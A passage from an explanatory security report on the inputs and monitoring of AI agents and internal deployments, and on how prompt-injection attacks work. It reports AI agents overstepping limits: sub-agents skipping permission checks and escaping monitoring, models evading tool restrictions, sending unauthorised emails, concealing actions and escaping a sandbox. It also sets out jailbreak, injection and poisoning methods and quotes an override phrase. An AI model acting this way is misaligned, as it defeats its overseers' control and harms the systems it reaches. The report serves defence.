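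To assign authority to each input, the team can start from the order of priority that developers already train into their models. The vendor documents that Damianakis and Psounis summarise give no authority to web pages, uploads, tool results, retrieved documents, messages from other agents, automatically saved memories or tool descriptions from outside servers. This ranking isn't a standard, and vendors disagree about how much weight to give the model's own earlier turns.

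The tools a model can call determine how much harm can come through an input channel. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that a string harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

### Text from customers and calling software

Anyone who can open the chat window can send chat messages. The shop's software receives each message before the model does, and the text has the user's authority.

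A company that calls a model through an API writes the system prompt and can also send earlier turns of the conversation with role labels of its own choosing. A turn labelled as the model's may therefore contain text the model never wrote. The caller still doesn't get the highest authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, separates root-level rules from defaults that developers or users can override.

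The shop could create the same problem for itself. If its server stores the conversation, a customer can only add messages. If the customer's browser stores it and sends it back on every turn, the customer can also rewrite what the agent said earlier. The conversation history therefore needs its own entry in the inventory, with whoever stores it listed as a writer.

Uploads arrive from the customer, but anyone could have written them. Images and audio are also harder to check because people and models perceive them differently. *Security and Risk Implications of Transformer-Based Large Language Models* describes text in images that is too faint for a person to notice but still reaches the model. Staff therefore can't tell what the model will read in a photo of a broken kettle by glancing at it. If software extracts text from the image, the shop should log that text. If the model processes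 the image directly, there is no extracted text to log, so the shop has to keep the image itself.

### Text that software fetches

Many agents have a retrieval store, a collection of documents that software searches for passages related to the user's question. Anyone who can add or edit a document can put text into the agent's input, and a single bad document can reach every customer who asks about its subject. The operator can check documents when they enter the store but has to check them again after each edit.

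Anyone can write a web page. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 prompt injections, about one per 100,000 addresses, and a Google measurement in which malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The shop shouldn't treat this rate as its own risk, because attackers who want to reach shopping agents will put injections on pages those agents read. Pages can also contain text that browsers don't display, such as white letters on a white background, and their owners can change them at any time. A log of the addresses the agent visited therefore doesn't reliably show what text it received.

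Tool results come from the company that runs the service and from everyone who fills in its free-text fields, such as the courier's drivers. A reply from another company's agent is harder to trace. If the shop's agent checks a kettle's warranty with the manufacturer's agent, the reply may depend on anything the manufacturer's agent has read. The shop can't list everyone who wrote that material, so the accurate entry is "unknown".

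Fine-tuning, which is further training on the operator's own examples, changes the model's weights, so the examples affect later conversations without appearing in any context. If the shop trains on old support chats, its past customers have written part of the training data. Deleting the file afterwards doesn't undo the training. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Foundry service, evaluates fine-tuned models for harmful responses but logs only whether each one is fit to deploy. An operator that wants to know how its data changed the model has to run its own tests before and after fine-tuning.

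### The support agent's inventory

Suppose the shop has added features since the kettle arrived broken. The courier now publishes its tracking tool through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. The agent now saves notes about customers, consults the manufacturer's warranty agent and runs on a model fine-tuned on old chats.

| Channel | Who can write to it | Does the shop see it before the model? | Authority it should carry | How long it persists |
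|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | The customer | Yes | User | The conversation |
| Conversation history | The shop's server, or the customer if the browser stores it | Yes | That of each original author | The conversation |
| Uploaded files and photos | Anyone | Yes, though staff may miss hidden text | None | The conversation, or until deletion if stored |
| Product documents | Shop staff and manufacturers | Yes | None | Until someone removes them |
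| Web pages | Anyone | Only if the shop's own software fetches them | None | The conversation |
| Delivery records | The courier and its drivers | Only if the shop's own software calls the tool | None | The conversation |
| The shop's tool descriptions | The shop | Yes | Developer | Until the shop changes them |
| The tracking tool's description | The courier | Only if the shop's software fetches it | None | Until the courier changes it |
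| Saved notes about customers | The model, after reading any of the above | Yes, if the shop stores them | None | Until someone deletes them |
| Warranty agent's replies | Unknown | Yes | None | The conversation |
| Fine-tuning examples | Shop staff and past customers | Yes | None | Until the shop replaces the model |

The agent can look up orders, issue refunds and send email, and it reads everything in one context, so text from any channel could affect any of those actions. The shop can change this only by splitting the work between models. For example, a model without access to the refund tool could read web pages, but its summary would then become another input to the model that issues refunds.

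Teams often leave out the tracking tool's description because they consider tool descriptions part of their own configuration. The original breakdown of the shop's 8,000 tokens attributed all 1,400 tokens of tool descriptions to the shop. If the courier wrote 400 of them, outsiders wrote 6,400 tokens, or 80% of the context instead of 75%.

The position of those 400 tokens matters more than their number. If the shop's software puts the courier's description in the developer message, alongside those of the shop's own tools, text that should carry no authority gets the same tag as the shop's instructions. The description is also in the context before the customer types anything, even in conversations that never use the tool. And because the courier's server supplies the description, the courier can change it after the shop has approved it. The shop can guard against unreviewed changes by keeping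 a copy of the approved text and refusing to load a different version until someone has read it.

An agent's saved notes become input when it reads them in a later conversation, but they are easy to miss because engineers think of them as output. Suppose a customer uploads a file in March that falsely describes the shop's refund policy, and the agent saves the claim as a fact about the customer's account. In October the note appears in the context without the file and looks like the shop's own record. If the agent shares notes between accounts, one customer's upload can affect another customer's refund. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list this risk as cross-user memory contamination.

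A preference the customer set deliberately can carry the user's authority, but a note the model wrote on its own initiative shouldn't. Each note therefore needs a record of where it came from, including the date, the conversation and every outside source in the context when the model wrote it.

### Who can monitor what

The inventory lists the model's inputs. Who can monitor them depends on who runs the model and who runs the application around it.

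| Arrangement | What the model's developer can observe | What a cloud host can observe | What the application's operator can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own application | Messages, exact tokens, hidden states, reasoning and tool calls | Not applicable | The developer is the operator |
| Third party on the developer's interface | Exact tokens, hidden states, reasoning and requested tool calls, but often not provenance | Not applicable | Provenance, its own users' accounts, tool actions and replies |
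| Model on a cloud host | Usually nothing, unless the host shares data | Exact tokens, hidden states, reasoning and requested tool calls | The same as on the developer's interface |
| Released weights on the operator's machines | Nothing | Not applicable | Everything |

Contracts narrow these technical possibilities. A developer sees the most in its own application, where it can connect a strange reply to the account, the uploaded file and the hidden states. When a third party builds on the developer's interface, that information is split between the two companies.

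A cloud host adds a third party. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, runs models on its Bedrock service in accounts that the model developers can't access. Microsoft likewise states that prompts and replies are not available to OpenAI. This promise covers only what Microsoft calls Azure Direct Models, so a customer must check whether a model has that label. Under these arrangements, the developer, which knows the model best, can't see how people use it.

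Google Cloud has different rules for models it classes as Advanced AI, which include recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It logs all their prompts and responses for up to 30 days, and both Google and the model providers run automated tools on the logged data. Google Cloud also says that customers using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 must agree to share the data with Anthropic. However, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's tools analyse the data there, but an operator with confidentiality obligations should get written confirmation of whether the data leaves Google's cloud.

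These arrangements also change quickly. When Fable 5 arrived on Bedrock in June 2026, AWS told customers to turn on a setting that let AWS share their data with the model's provider. InfoQ (2026) reported that three days after launch, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke all access to the model, citing a US export-control directive. Fable 5 later returned under different terms. According to AWS's *Data retention*, the sharing setting is now a legacy option that shares nothing, and AWS does the human review that Anthropic requires. An inventory should therefore include the date someone last checked the provider's terms.

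With released weights, an operator can read every token and hidden state, which the shop can't do with its rented model. But an operator who intends harm can run the model without a monitor, and the developer will never know. Renting an open-weight model from a cloud host doesn't necessarily add oversight. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps suspicious traffic to OpenAI's other models for up to 30 days, but exempts the gpt-oss models from this rule.

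### What retention agreements leave in the logs

A provider that can read a prompt as it arrives may not still have a copy a week later. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts, responses and the output of its classifiers. Approved customers can choose zero data retention, which keeps their content out of those logs. OpenAI makes these customers responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its policies.

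Even for a customer with zero data retention, OpenAI keeps uploaded files, stored conversations and searchable document stores until the customer deletes them. Images that its scanners flag as possible child sexual abuse material still go to manual review. Data the model sends to an outside tool server falls under that server's retention policy. A shop that signs a zero-retention agreement and then uses stored conversations loses the abuse logs, but its customers' messages stay on OpenAI's servers.

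Zero retention doesn't switch off all monitoring. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that its real-time classifiers still check all traffic from customers with zero retention. But the provider can no longer compare requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. If each has a 2% chance and the attempts are independent, 100 of them have an 87% chance of at least one success. A classifier that examines each request separately may not flag any of them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks for zero-retention customers examine each request separately. Microsoft also warns that its abuse detection may be less accurate without human review.

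For this reason, Anthropic requires at least 30 days' retention by default for its Fable and Mythos models on every platform. On Bedrock, customers with zero retention set on their accounts get an error when they call Fable 5, unless they have an exemption. Anthropic's staff can't read the retained conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open content that automated systems have flagged, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

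OpenAI's alternative, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related requests while the content stays in customer-controlled storage. OpenAI is also developing a version in which OpenAI stores the content, encrypted with the customer's keys. When the system detects a risk, OpenAI receives only the risk's category and severity, and the customer receives the full alert. This works well if the customer is honest and one of its users is the attacker. If the customer is the attacker, OpenAI can cut off the customer's access but can't read the conversations to check whether the alert was right.

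Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' approaches in August, but the approaches have since moved closer together. Anthropic plans to let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control, and some customers can use zero retention with Fable models until that option is ready. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models.

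Google Cloud does not encrypt its abuse-monitoring logs with customers' own keys, so a customer can't make those logs unreadable by revoking its key. For its ordinary models, Google Cloud may log suspicious prompts for up to 90 days, but customers with a master agreement are exempt by default.

The shop can't rely on these logs for its own investigations because it has no guaranteed access to them, and 30 days is too short to trace a refund in October to the note saved in March that caused it. It needs its own log, with entries kept at least as long as content lasts in the most persistent channel in the inventory. This log would need little storage. At about four bytes per token, a context of 8,000 tokens takes 32 kilobytes, so 1,000 requests a day add up to roughly one gigabyte a month.

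Privacy is a more serious constraint, because the log will contain customers' names, addresses and complaints. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang include insiders with access to logs among the attackers they consider. The shop should limit who can read the full text, record each time someone reads it, and delete text once no saved note or stored document depends on it.

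## Listing the inputs of an internal deployment

In the shop's chat window, text under the user tag comes from a customer or from a file the customer uploaded. A company that develops models also uses them internally to write code, run experiments and test other models. In these uses, software often supplies the text under the user tag, so an inventory of internal inputs has to record what started each request as well as who wrote the text.

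### Who or what sends the prompts

| Traffic | Who writes the text under the user tag | What else the model may read |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's chat | The employee | Pasted code, internal documents |
| Contractor's rating session | The contractor | Earlier turns of the conversation |
| Coding agent | The employee who gives it a task | Source code, command output, web pages |
| Sub-agent | The agent that started it | Whatever its own tools return |
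| Scheduled script | A template's author, plus whoever wrote the data that fills it | Logs, data files |
| Evaluation harness | The authors of the test, or another model | Simulated tools, sometimes real websites |
| Training environment | The authors of the task, or another model | Simulated tools, sometimes real ones |

Contractors compare a model's answers, and the developer trains later versions on their ratings. An evaluation harness is software that gives a model test tasks and scores the results. A training environment also scores results, but uses the scores to adjust the model's weights.

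Suppose an engineer at an AI company types 20 messages to a coding agent in one day. The agent starts 30 sub-agents and writes the opening message for each. Overnight, a script running on the engineer's credentials sends 5,000 test questions to a new model. The log then contains 5,050 user messages from one account, and the engineer typed 0.4% of them.

Rules based on user identity work badly on such an account. A limit of 1,000 messages a day would stop the tests every night. A limit of 10,000 would let someone with the engineer's stolen password send another 4,000 messages unnoticed. Providers usually suspend a hostile customer's account, but suspending this one would stop the night's tests and not an agent that has its own credentials.

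The user tag can also give text more authority than it deserves. If the coding agent reads a hostile web page and copies a sentence from it into a sub-agent's opening message, that sentence moves from tool rank to user rank. The software can prevent this by passing the provenance record with the message, so that the sub-agent's instructions carry no more authority than the least trusted text the first agent has read.

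Tests cause a different problem, because some of the questions are deliberately harmful. If 500 of the 5,000 questions are harmful, a good jailbreak monitor will raise about 500 alarms for a routine job. The team could exempt traffic labelled as a test, but then anyone able to add the label could use it to avoid monitoring. Only the system that launches approved jobs should therefore set the label, and the log should show who approved each job.

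### Fewer safeguards and more privileges

Developers train the models they sell to refuse harmful requests, and they usually add filters. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that developers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, in their own research. A team measuring whether a model could help build a weapon, for example, learns little from refusals. The inventory must list the model version for each channel, because a prompt that fails a hundred times against the public version may work on the first try against the internal one. Contractors may also get weaker safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic left its bioweapon filters off for some contractor traffic for eleven months.

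Employees also use models that nobody outside the company has tried. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* states that the company deployed Claude Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it. The Next Web reported in August that Anthropic also has an internal model, called Model 2, that it doesn't plan to release. Customers can't report odd behaviour in a model they have never used, so the developer has to find it alone.

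The shop's agent can issue refunds, which the shop can often reverse. An internal agent may be able to read unpublished code, write experimental code, start training runs and call other models. It may also inherit the credentials of the employee who started it. The routes to serious harm that Anthropic considers include backdoors in code, poisoned training data for future models and a model copying itself out of the company. Poisoned data could go unnoticed until long after the agent that wrote it had shut down.

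The developer runs both the model and the surrounding software, so it could in principle log everything. However, while outside customers must use an interface that meters and logs their requests, employees may have other ways to reach the model.

The security blog rud.is (2026) recounts an incident from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Outdated instructions led an agent to start sub-agents with a setting that skips permission checks. The sub-agents ran outside the company's monitoring, and staff discovered them only because one deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that it says would very likely have blocked the permission bypass.

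### What Anthropic says it monitors

In February, Anthropic listed automatic offline monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, along with monitoring of pull requests, security monitoring and whatever staff noticed in ordinary use. Offline monitoring examines records after the model has acted. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, so checking it can stop a bad change before it takes effect. In April, Anthropic said it hoped to improve the coverage of its internal monitoring.

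The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* also covers offline monitoring during training and evaluations, and sandboxes and blocking classifiers for internal deployments. A sandbox is an environment that limits what a program can reach, and a blocking classifier can stop an action before it happens. But rud.is pointed out that offline monitoring still missed some employees and some use of sensitive computing clusters.

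At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that offline monitoring now covered "most other forms" of internal work by its frontier agents. The company was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. This is a clear improvement on February, but agents started in unusual ways, like the one that deleted the jobs, are the most likely to still lack offline monitoring.

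Training environments need a different kind of monitor, because if its alarms reduce the model's reward, training may teach the model to avoid alarms instead of the behaviour that causes them. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and built a classifier with modifications to avoid creating that incentive. Most of this training has resumed, though some environments stayed paused until staff could review them by hand.

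These are the company's own accounts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside opinion in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review relied on the August report alone, so it could test the company's argument but not its monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing.

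### Insiders and stolen accounts

An outsider who attacks the shop's agent has to overcome the shop's instructions, but an employee of the developer may be able to rewrite them. Kwon and Casper note that internal users can sometimes edit system prompts, adjust the model's behavioural guidelines or change its connections to other tools. Training a model to follow higher-priority instructions first does not protect against such a user, whose text already has the highest priority available to an operator. An employee could also redirect an agent by accident with a badly written prompt.

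Someone who steals the employee's account gains the same powers, possibly including access to a helpful-only model. Everything the thief does is then logged under a trusted colleague's name.

A prompt's content may not reveal the thief, because safety researchers legitimately ask models about weapons and computer intrusion. The inventory should therefore record which accounts can use which model versions, who last changed each agent's system prompt and which credentials each job uses. An alarm could then go off when someone who works on image generation opens a helpful-only model for the first time and asks it about nerve agents, but not when a safety researcher asks the same question.

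### Models that exceed their authorised scope

Internal agents have also acted without their operators' authorisation when nobody was attacking them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of case. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal and considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins at three organisations that it disclosed in the summer in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

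Earlier models did similar things. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic's account that Opus 4.6, in rare instances during internal pilot use, sent unauthorised emails and aggressively acquired authentication tokens. The model was apparently trying to complete its assigned tasks.

In such cases, the context contains no hostile instructions for a monitor to find. The monitor must instead compare the model's actions with a written record of what the operator authorised. A request to a URL-shortening service looks like ordinary browsing unless the job's record lists the addresses that the agent may visit. The inventory should therefore state each job's scope, including the machines and data it may use, whether it may contact outsiders and when its permission ends.

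Developers also worry about models that deliberately pursue dangerous goals. Anthropic puts this in the same threat category as innocent mistakes in high-stakes settings, and a record of the model's actions helps with both. A model's own explanation is less reliable evidence. In April, Anthropic reported that earlier versions of the model it was assessing had, in rare cases, concealed what they were doing.

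METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents keeps working on its own without anyone's approval or knowledge. METR tested the companies' most capable internal models and received non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. It concluded that internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust against efforts to find and stop them.

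That judgement covers what was possible in early 2026, and METR expected the robustness to grow substantially within months. The companies could also withdraw without public notice and redact their own information, and METR admits that its need for good relations with them affected some decisions. The concern was plausible, since agents in an OpenAI evaluation escaped their sandbox in July and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

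### What the law requires

Many legal duties on AI developers begin when they release a model, which may never happen to a model that a developer keeps for itself. The main laws that do reach internal use treat it differently:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| When internal use counts | When it is "extensive", for some duties | The same | Probably when the developer puts a system containing the model into service for its own use |
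| Regular reporting | Confidential summaries of risk from internal use, normally every quarter | Confidential quarterly summaries | A high-level safety framework, and a detailed report once a model counts as on the market |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

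SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They also send the state confidential quarterly summaries. Kwon and Casper point out that the law never defines "extensively", so it's unclear whether it means the number of requests, the length of use or how much the company relies on the results. The public reports still depend on a model's release to someone outside the company.

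New York's provisions are nearly identical, but large developers must also register with an office of the state's Department of Financial Services and renew every two years. This gives the regulator a list of companies, though not of their internal models. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it lacks SB 53's protections for employees who report safety concerns. Developers must register from November 2026 and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (WXXI News, 2026) and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026).

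Whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment depends on interpretation. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but its article on scope mentions general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, closes much of that gap by treating a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. It also exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, so a developer could argue that some research agents fall outside the Act. A separate exemption for scientific research is narrow, and Kwon and Casper doubt that it covers using AI to speed up commercial model development.

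The EU Code of Practice asks signatories to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release. Kwon and Casper expect regulators to see mostly high-level frameworks for internal models, because detailed reports are required only when a company places a model on the market. This expectation is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97, under which most internal models in operational use would count as on the market and need such a report. They acknowledge that key boundaries remain untested.

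All three regimes also let developers decide which changes are big enough to report between scheduled dates. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. If the company considers each change minor, it doesn't have to disclose any of them separately, even though the system may be far more capable by March.

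Regulators also have trouble asking the right questions. They can't demand documents about an internal model unless they know it exists, and there are no customer complaints or press reviews to alert them. SB 53 and RAISE help by requiring summaries, but neither gives the regulator a way to check them against the underlying data. Even someone who knows what to ask may learn little. After Anthropic disclosed its evaluation incidents, the office of US Rep. Casar complained that the company had not fully answered which internal systems a compromised model could reach.

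### What developers could disclose

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes what such reports should contain. It defines an internally deployed model by the work it does, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. Kwon and Casper count only models available exclusively inside the company. Their definition would exclude Opus 4.6 as soon as customers could buy it, even if employees kept using it to write training code. The definition based on work is better for deciding what to monitor.

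The proposal has 15 questions on capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. They include how long agents run without human steering, what share of the company's computing for running models goes to internal ones, who has access and which uses the company prohibits. Charnock and colleagues would give priority to four:

- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
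- how the capabilities of internal models differ from those of public ones
- what safety measures apply to internal models
- what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and by what method

Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change in how they use the models. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details. This split answers the most serious objection, that a full description of the monitors would help attackers or a misaligned model evade them. Charnock and colleagues also recognise that news of one company shifting computing power to internal research could push its competitors to do the same, a problem the split does less to address.

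The question about human review requires a number, which makes it harder to answer with generalities. If experts review 95% of 10,000 changes, 500 go in without expert review. But none of the 15 questions is about the share of internal traffic that the monitors cover. Anthropic could have truthfully listed offline monitoring among its safety measures even though it did not cover the sub-agents that deleted the jobs.

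Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, though they think a written record gives developers little incentive to mislead. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving independent evaluators continuous, employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. The evaluators would check, among other things, whether the monitors cover the agents' important activity, and would publish detailed findings at least quarterly. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators, and Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic could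 not have reported itself, because nobody had previously identified them.

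## Tracing attacks carried by text in the context

An input inventory lists the places where text can enter. To decide what to log and watch, a security team also has to trace hostile text from each place to the harm it could cause. For each route, the team needs to know the entry point, the property of the model that the text exploits, the steps that lead to harm and the traces those steps leave in the records.

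### Jailbreaks and direct injection

Jailbreaks and direct injections enter through the user's message and exploit the training that makes a model follow instructions. In a chatbot without tools, a jailbreak causes harm in one step, because the reply is the harmful text. In an agent, it can also lead to a harmful tool call.

In a direct injection at the shop, a customer asks for a refund above the limit and claims that a manager has approved it. The agent gives this claim more weight than the shop's rule and requests the refund, and the shop's software pays it. The records show the message, the tool call and the amount under that customer's account. Because the agent's replies are partly random, an attacker can resend a failed request with small changes. The account's records may therefore also show several refusals before the success, unless the attacker spread the attempts over several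 accounts.

Some customers try to obtain the shop's instructions rather than its money. The damage depends on what the instructions contain. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise operators to treat a prompt as configuration that outsiders may recover, so it shouldn't contain passwords. This attack requires no tool call, so only the reply shows whether it succeeded. The shop can search replies for long passages from its instructions, but the search will miss a translated or paraphrased leak.

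### Pressure built up over many turns

In a crescendo attack, the user starts with harmless requests and escalates in small steps. The attack works because the model bases each reply on the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies. Damianakis and Psounis classify it as commitment, a persuasion technique that uses earlier concessions to obtain a larger one.

At the shop, a customer might first get the agent to agree that the kettle arrived broken, then that the delay was the shop's fault, and then that a fair shop would make up for both. Finally, the customer asks for an oversized refund, appealing to a principle the agent has already accepted. Each message would look reasonable to a monitor that reads them one at a time. The attack's trace is the direction of the conversation, so a monitor needs the earlier turns, including the agent's replies, to find it.

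Compaction can erase this trace. If the software replaces the first thirty turns with a summary, the summary may keep "the shop accepts responsibility for the delay" and drop the questions that led the agent to say so. The team should therefore keep the original turns in its log even after they leave the agent's context.

### Fabricated earlier turns

An attacker who can write the conversation history can insert a turn in which the agent has already promised a refund, instead of having to persuade the model to promise one. The model has no memory between requests, so it has nothing to compare the history with. In a variant called many-shot priming, the attacker inserts a long series of invented exchanges in which the assistant complies with similar requests, and the model continues the pattern.

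The shop can detect an altered history without judging its content. If its server stores a copy or cryptographic fingerprint of every reply it sends, it can reject a history that contains a reply it never sent.

Other fabricated turns appear in a single message or document laid out like a conversation. The server's copy of the history is intact, and the trace is text in that message or document that resembles role markers or an assistant's reply. Damianakis and Psounis report that fake chat-template markers in a tool's output can override the order of priority that developers train into models. They group forged reasoning with these markers because it also presents the attacker's words as the model's own output.

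### Indirect injection through web pages, email and files

In indirect injection, an attacker leaves text in a web page, an email or a file, and an honest user's question later causes the software to fetch it. The attacker doesn't need an account with the service. If the model treats the text as an instruction, the harm usually comes through a tool call or through data the model puts into an outgoing link.

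An injection may work without any direct input from the user (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*). For example, an assistant that automatically summarises new email reads a stranger's text as soon as it arrives.

Damianakis and Psounis examined thirteen publicly disclosed incidents, most of them in systems connected to tools. In GitHub Copilot, an instruction in a source-code comment could lead to commands running on the developer's machine. In Slack's AI assistant, the hostile text included a fake error message. The attack texts were mostly simple, and many of the attacks depended mainly on how the text reached the model or how the software displayed the result.

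The user's messages contain no sign of such an attack. The team has to look for cases where the agent reads outside text and then does something the user's request doesn't explain, such as writing to a new recipient. Finding these cases requires timestamps on both events and a copy of the text as the model received it.

### Manipulated tool descriptions

A tool description specifies what a tool does and when the model should call it. Developers train models to use this text as guidance. In an attack through this text, the attacker is whoever controls the server that supplies the description, or someone who has broken into that server.

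Suppose the courier's tracking tool adds fields for the customer's full address and phone number "to improve matching". The agent fills these in from the order record and sends them to the courier's server. Every call looks like a normal parcel lookup. Even if the agent never calls the tool, the tool's description could affect a refund decision by falsely stating that the courier's policy requires a refund for any late parcel.

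The clearest trace is a difference between the current description and the version the shop approved. A second is a tool argument that contains more data than the task needs. If the description was already hostile when the shop approved it, only the second trace will appear.

### Instructions that persist in memory or a retrieval store

An attack on memory, such as the false refund policy that the agent saved in March and read in October, spans two conversations, so the harmful action and the hostile visitor who caused it appear in separate logs. The model cannot independently check how a saved note came about.

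The provenance record for each note therefore needs an identifier that appears in both logs, so that an investigator can trace a strange refund to the note, and the note to the uploaded file. The identifier also helps with the repair. Deleting a bad note isn't enough if the agent has copied its claim into other notes, so the team has to find everything the agent saved while the bad note was in its context.

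Attacks on a retrieval store have an extra step, because the search software has to select the hostile passage before the model can read it. An attacker can make that likely by writing about something customers often ask about. If 5% of a thousand daily conversations are about leaking kettles, one planted document on that subject could reach 50 customers a day. The same document would then appear in many conversations that went wrong. This pattern is easy to find if the log records document identifiers and very hard to find if it records only the final replies.

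### Spread from one agent to another

One agent's output can become another's input. If the manufacturer's warranty agent follows a hostile instruction and repeats it in its reply, the shop's agent may also follow it and pass it on. The reply doesn't show the shop's agent what the warranty agent had read.

Whether such a text dies out or spreads depends on the average number of further agents that each affected agent affects. Suppose each one passes the text to 20 others and 4% of those follow it. The average is 0.8, and the expected total, including the first agent, is

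$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.8} = 5$$

At 6% the average is 1.2, and the text can keep spreading until no new agents remain. This invented example shows why a success rate that seems low in a test of one agent may still let the text spread through a network. Reducing the number of recipients lowers the average as effectively as reducing the success rate.

When attack text spreads between agents, the same passage, or a close paraphrase, appears in the outputs of agents that had no common source. To find where it started, the team needs message identifiers that survive each handover. These rarely exist between companies, so the shop may be able to trace the text only as far as the warranty agent's reply.

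### Why a list of known phrases cannot be complete

Many of these texts contain a phrase such as "ignore previous instructions", and a filter for known phrases is cheap to build. It will miss attacks however long the list becomes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are

$$(10^5)^{50} = 10^{250}$$

possible texts of 50 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, so this number shows only that nobody can test every text. A better argument comes from the way attackers build the ones that work.

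Damianakis and Psounis sort injections by how they are constructed, in a taxonomy called PIAtlas. Holding the attacker's request fixed, they identify six other parts of the text that the attacker can change to make the model comply. Each part defines a class, and they divide the classes into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. The classes don't depend on how the text reaches the model, so tool descriptions, saved notes and messages between agents are new channels for the same constructions.

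The percentages below compare 4,663 attack templates from existing benchmarks with 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and revised their attempts to get past its defences. A template can belong to several classes.

| Class | What the attacker changes | Example at the shop | Benchmarks | Contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | A page adds a step to the agent's task | 99% | 99% |
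| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | An upload has the layout of a refund-system reply | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How readable the text is to an inspector | A request arrives in an unusual encoding | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | A customer claims a manager's approval | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | The situation | A message claims that the chat is a staff exercise | 14% | 4% |
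| Output coercion | The form of the response | A message forbids the agent to refuse | 8% | 12% |

A phrase list matches wording, which an attacker can change without changing the request. Obfuscation does this by translating, encoding or splitting the text. Social engineering may need no suspicious words at all, since an honest customer might also write "my manager has approved this".

The contest suggests that attackers who face a defence rely more on disguise, although the comparison overstates part of the difference. One benchmark, ASB, supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 benchmark templates and contains almost no social engineering or obfuscation. Without it, social engineering would appear in about 52% of the benchmark templates, much closer to the contest's 67%. Obfuscation would rise only to about 9%, so that gap would remain large. The evidence also comes from a single contest, and Claude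 Opus 5.5 assigned the labels, though they closely matched one author's labels on 300 templates.

Damianakis and Psounis don't claim that the taxonomy is complete either, and they would add a class if a new kind of attack required it. They checked 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found none that needed a seventh class, but 709 of those categories described something other than how an attack is constructed, such as the attacker's goal. For a security team, the six classes are most useful as a test plan. The agent benchmarks commonly used to evaluate defences cover only two to four of them, so a defence that scores well may still be untested against several kinds of attack.

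Phrase lists also flag harmless text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) describes the scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that Damianakis and Psounis cite. The scan searched for 3,963 phrases and found 27,860 matches, of which only 12,075 (43%) were real injections. The rest came from sources such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. A phrase list can still catch careless attackers with little effort, but a lack of matches is not evidence that a text is safe.

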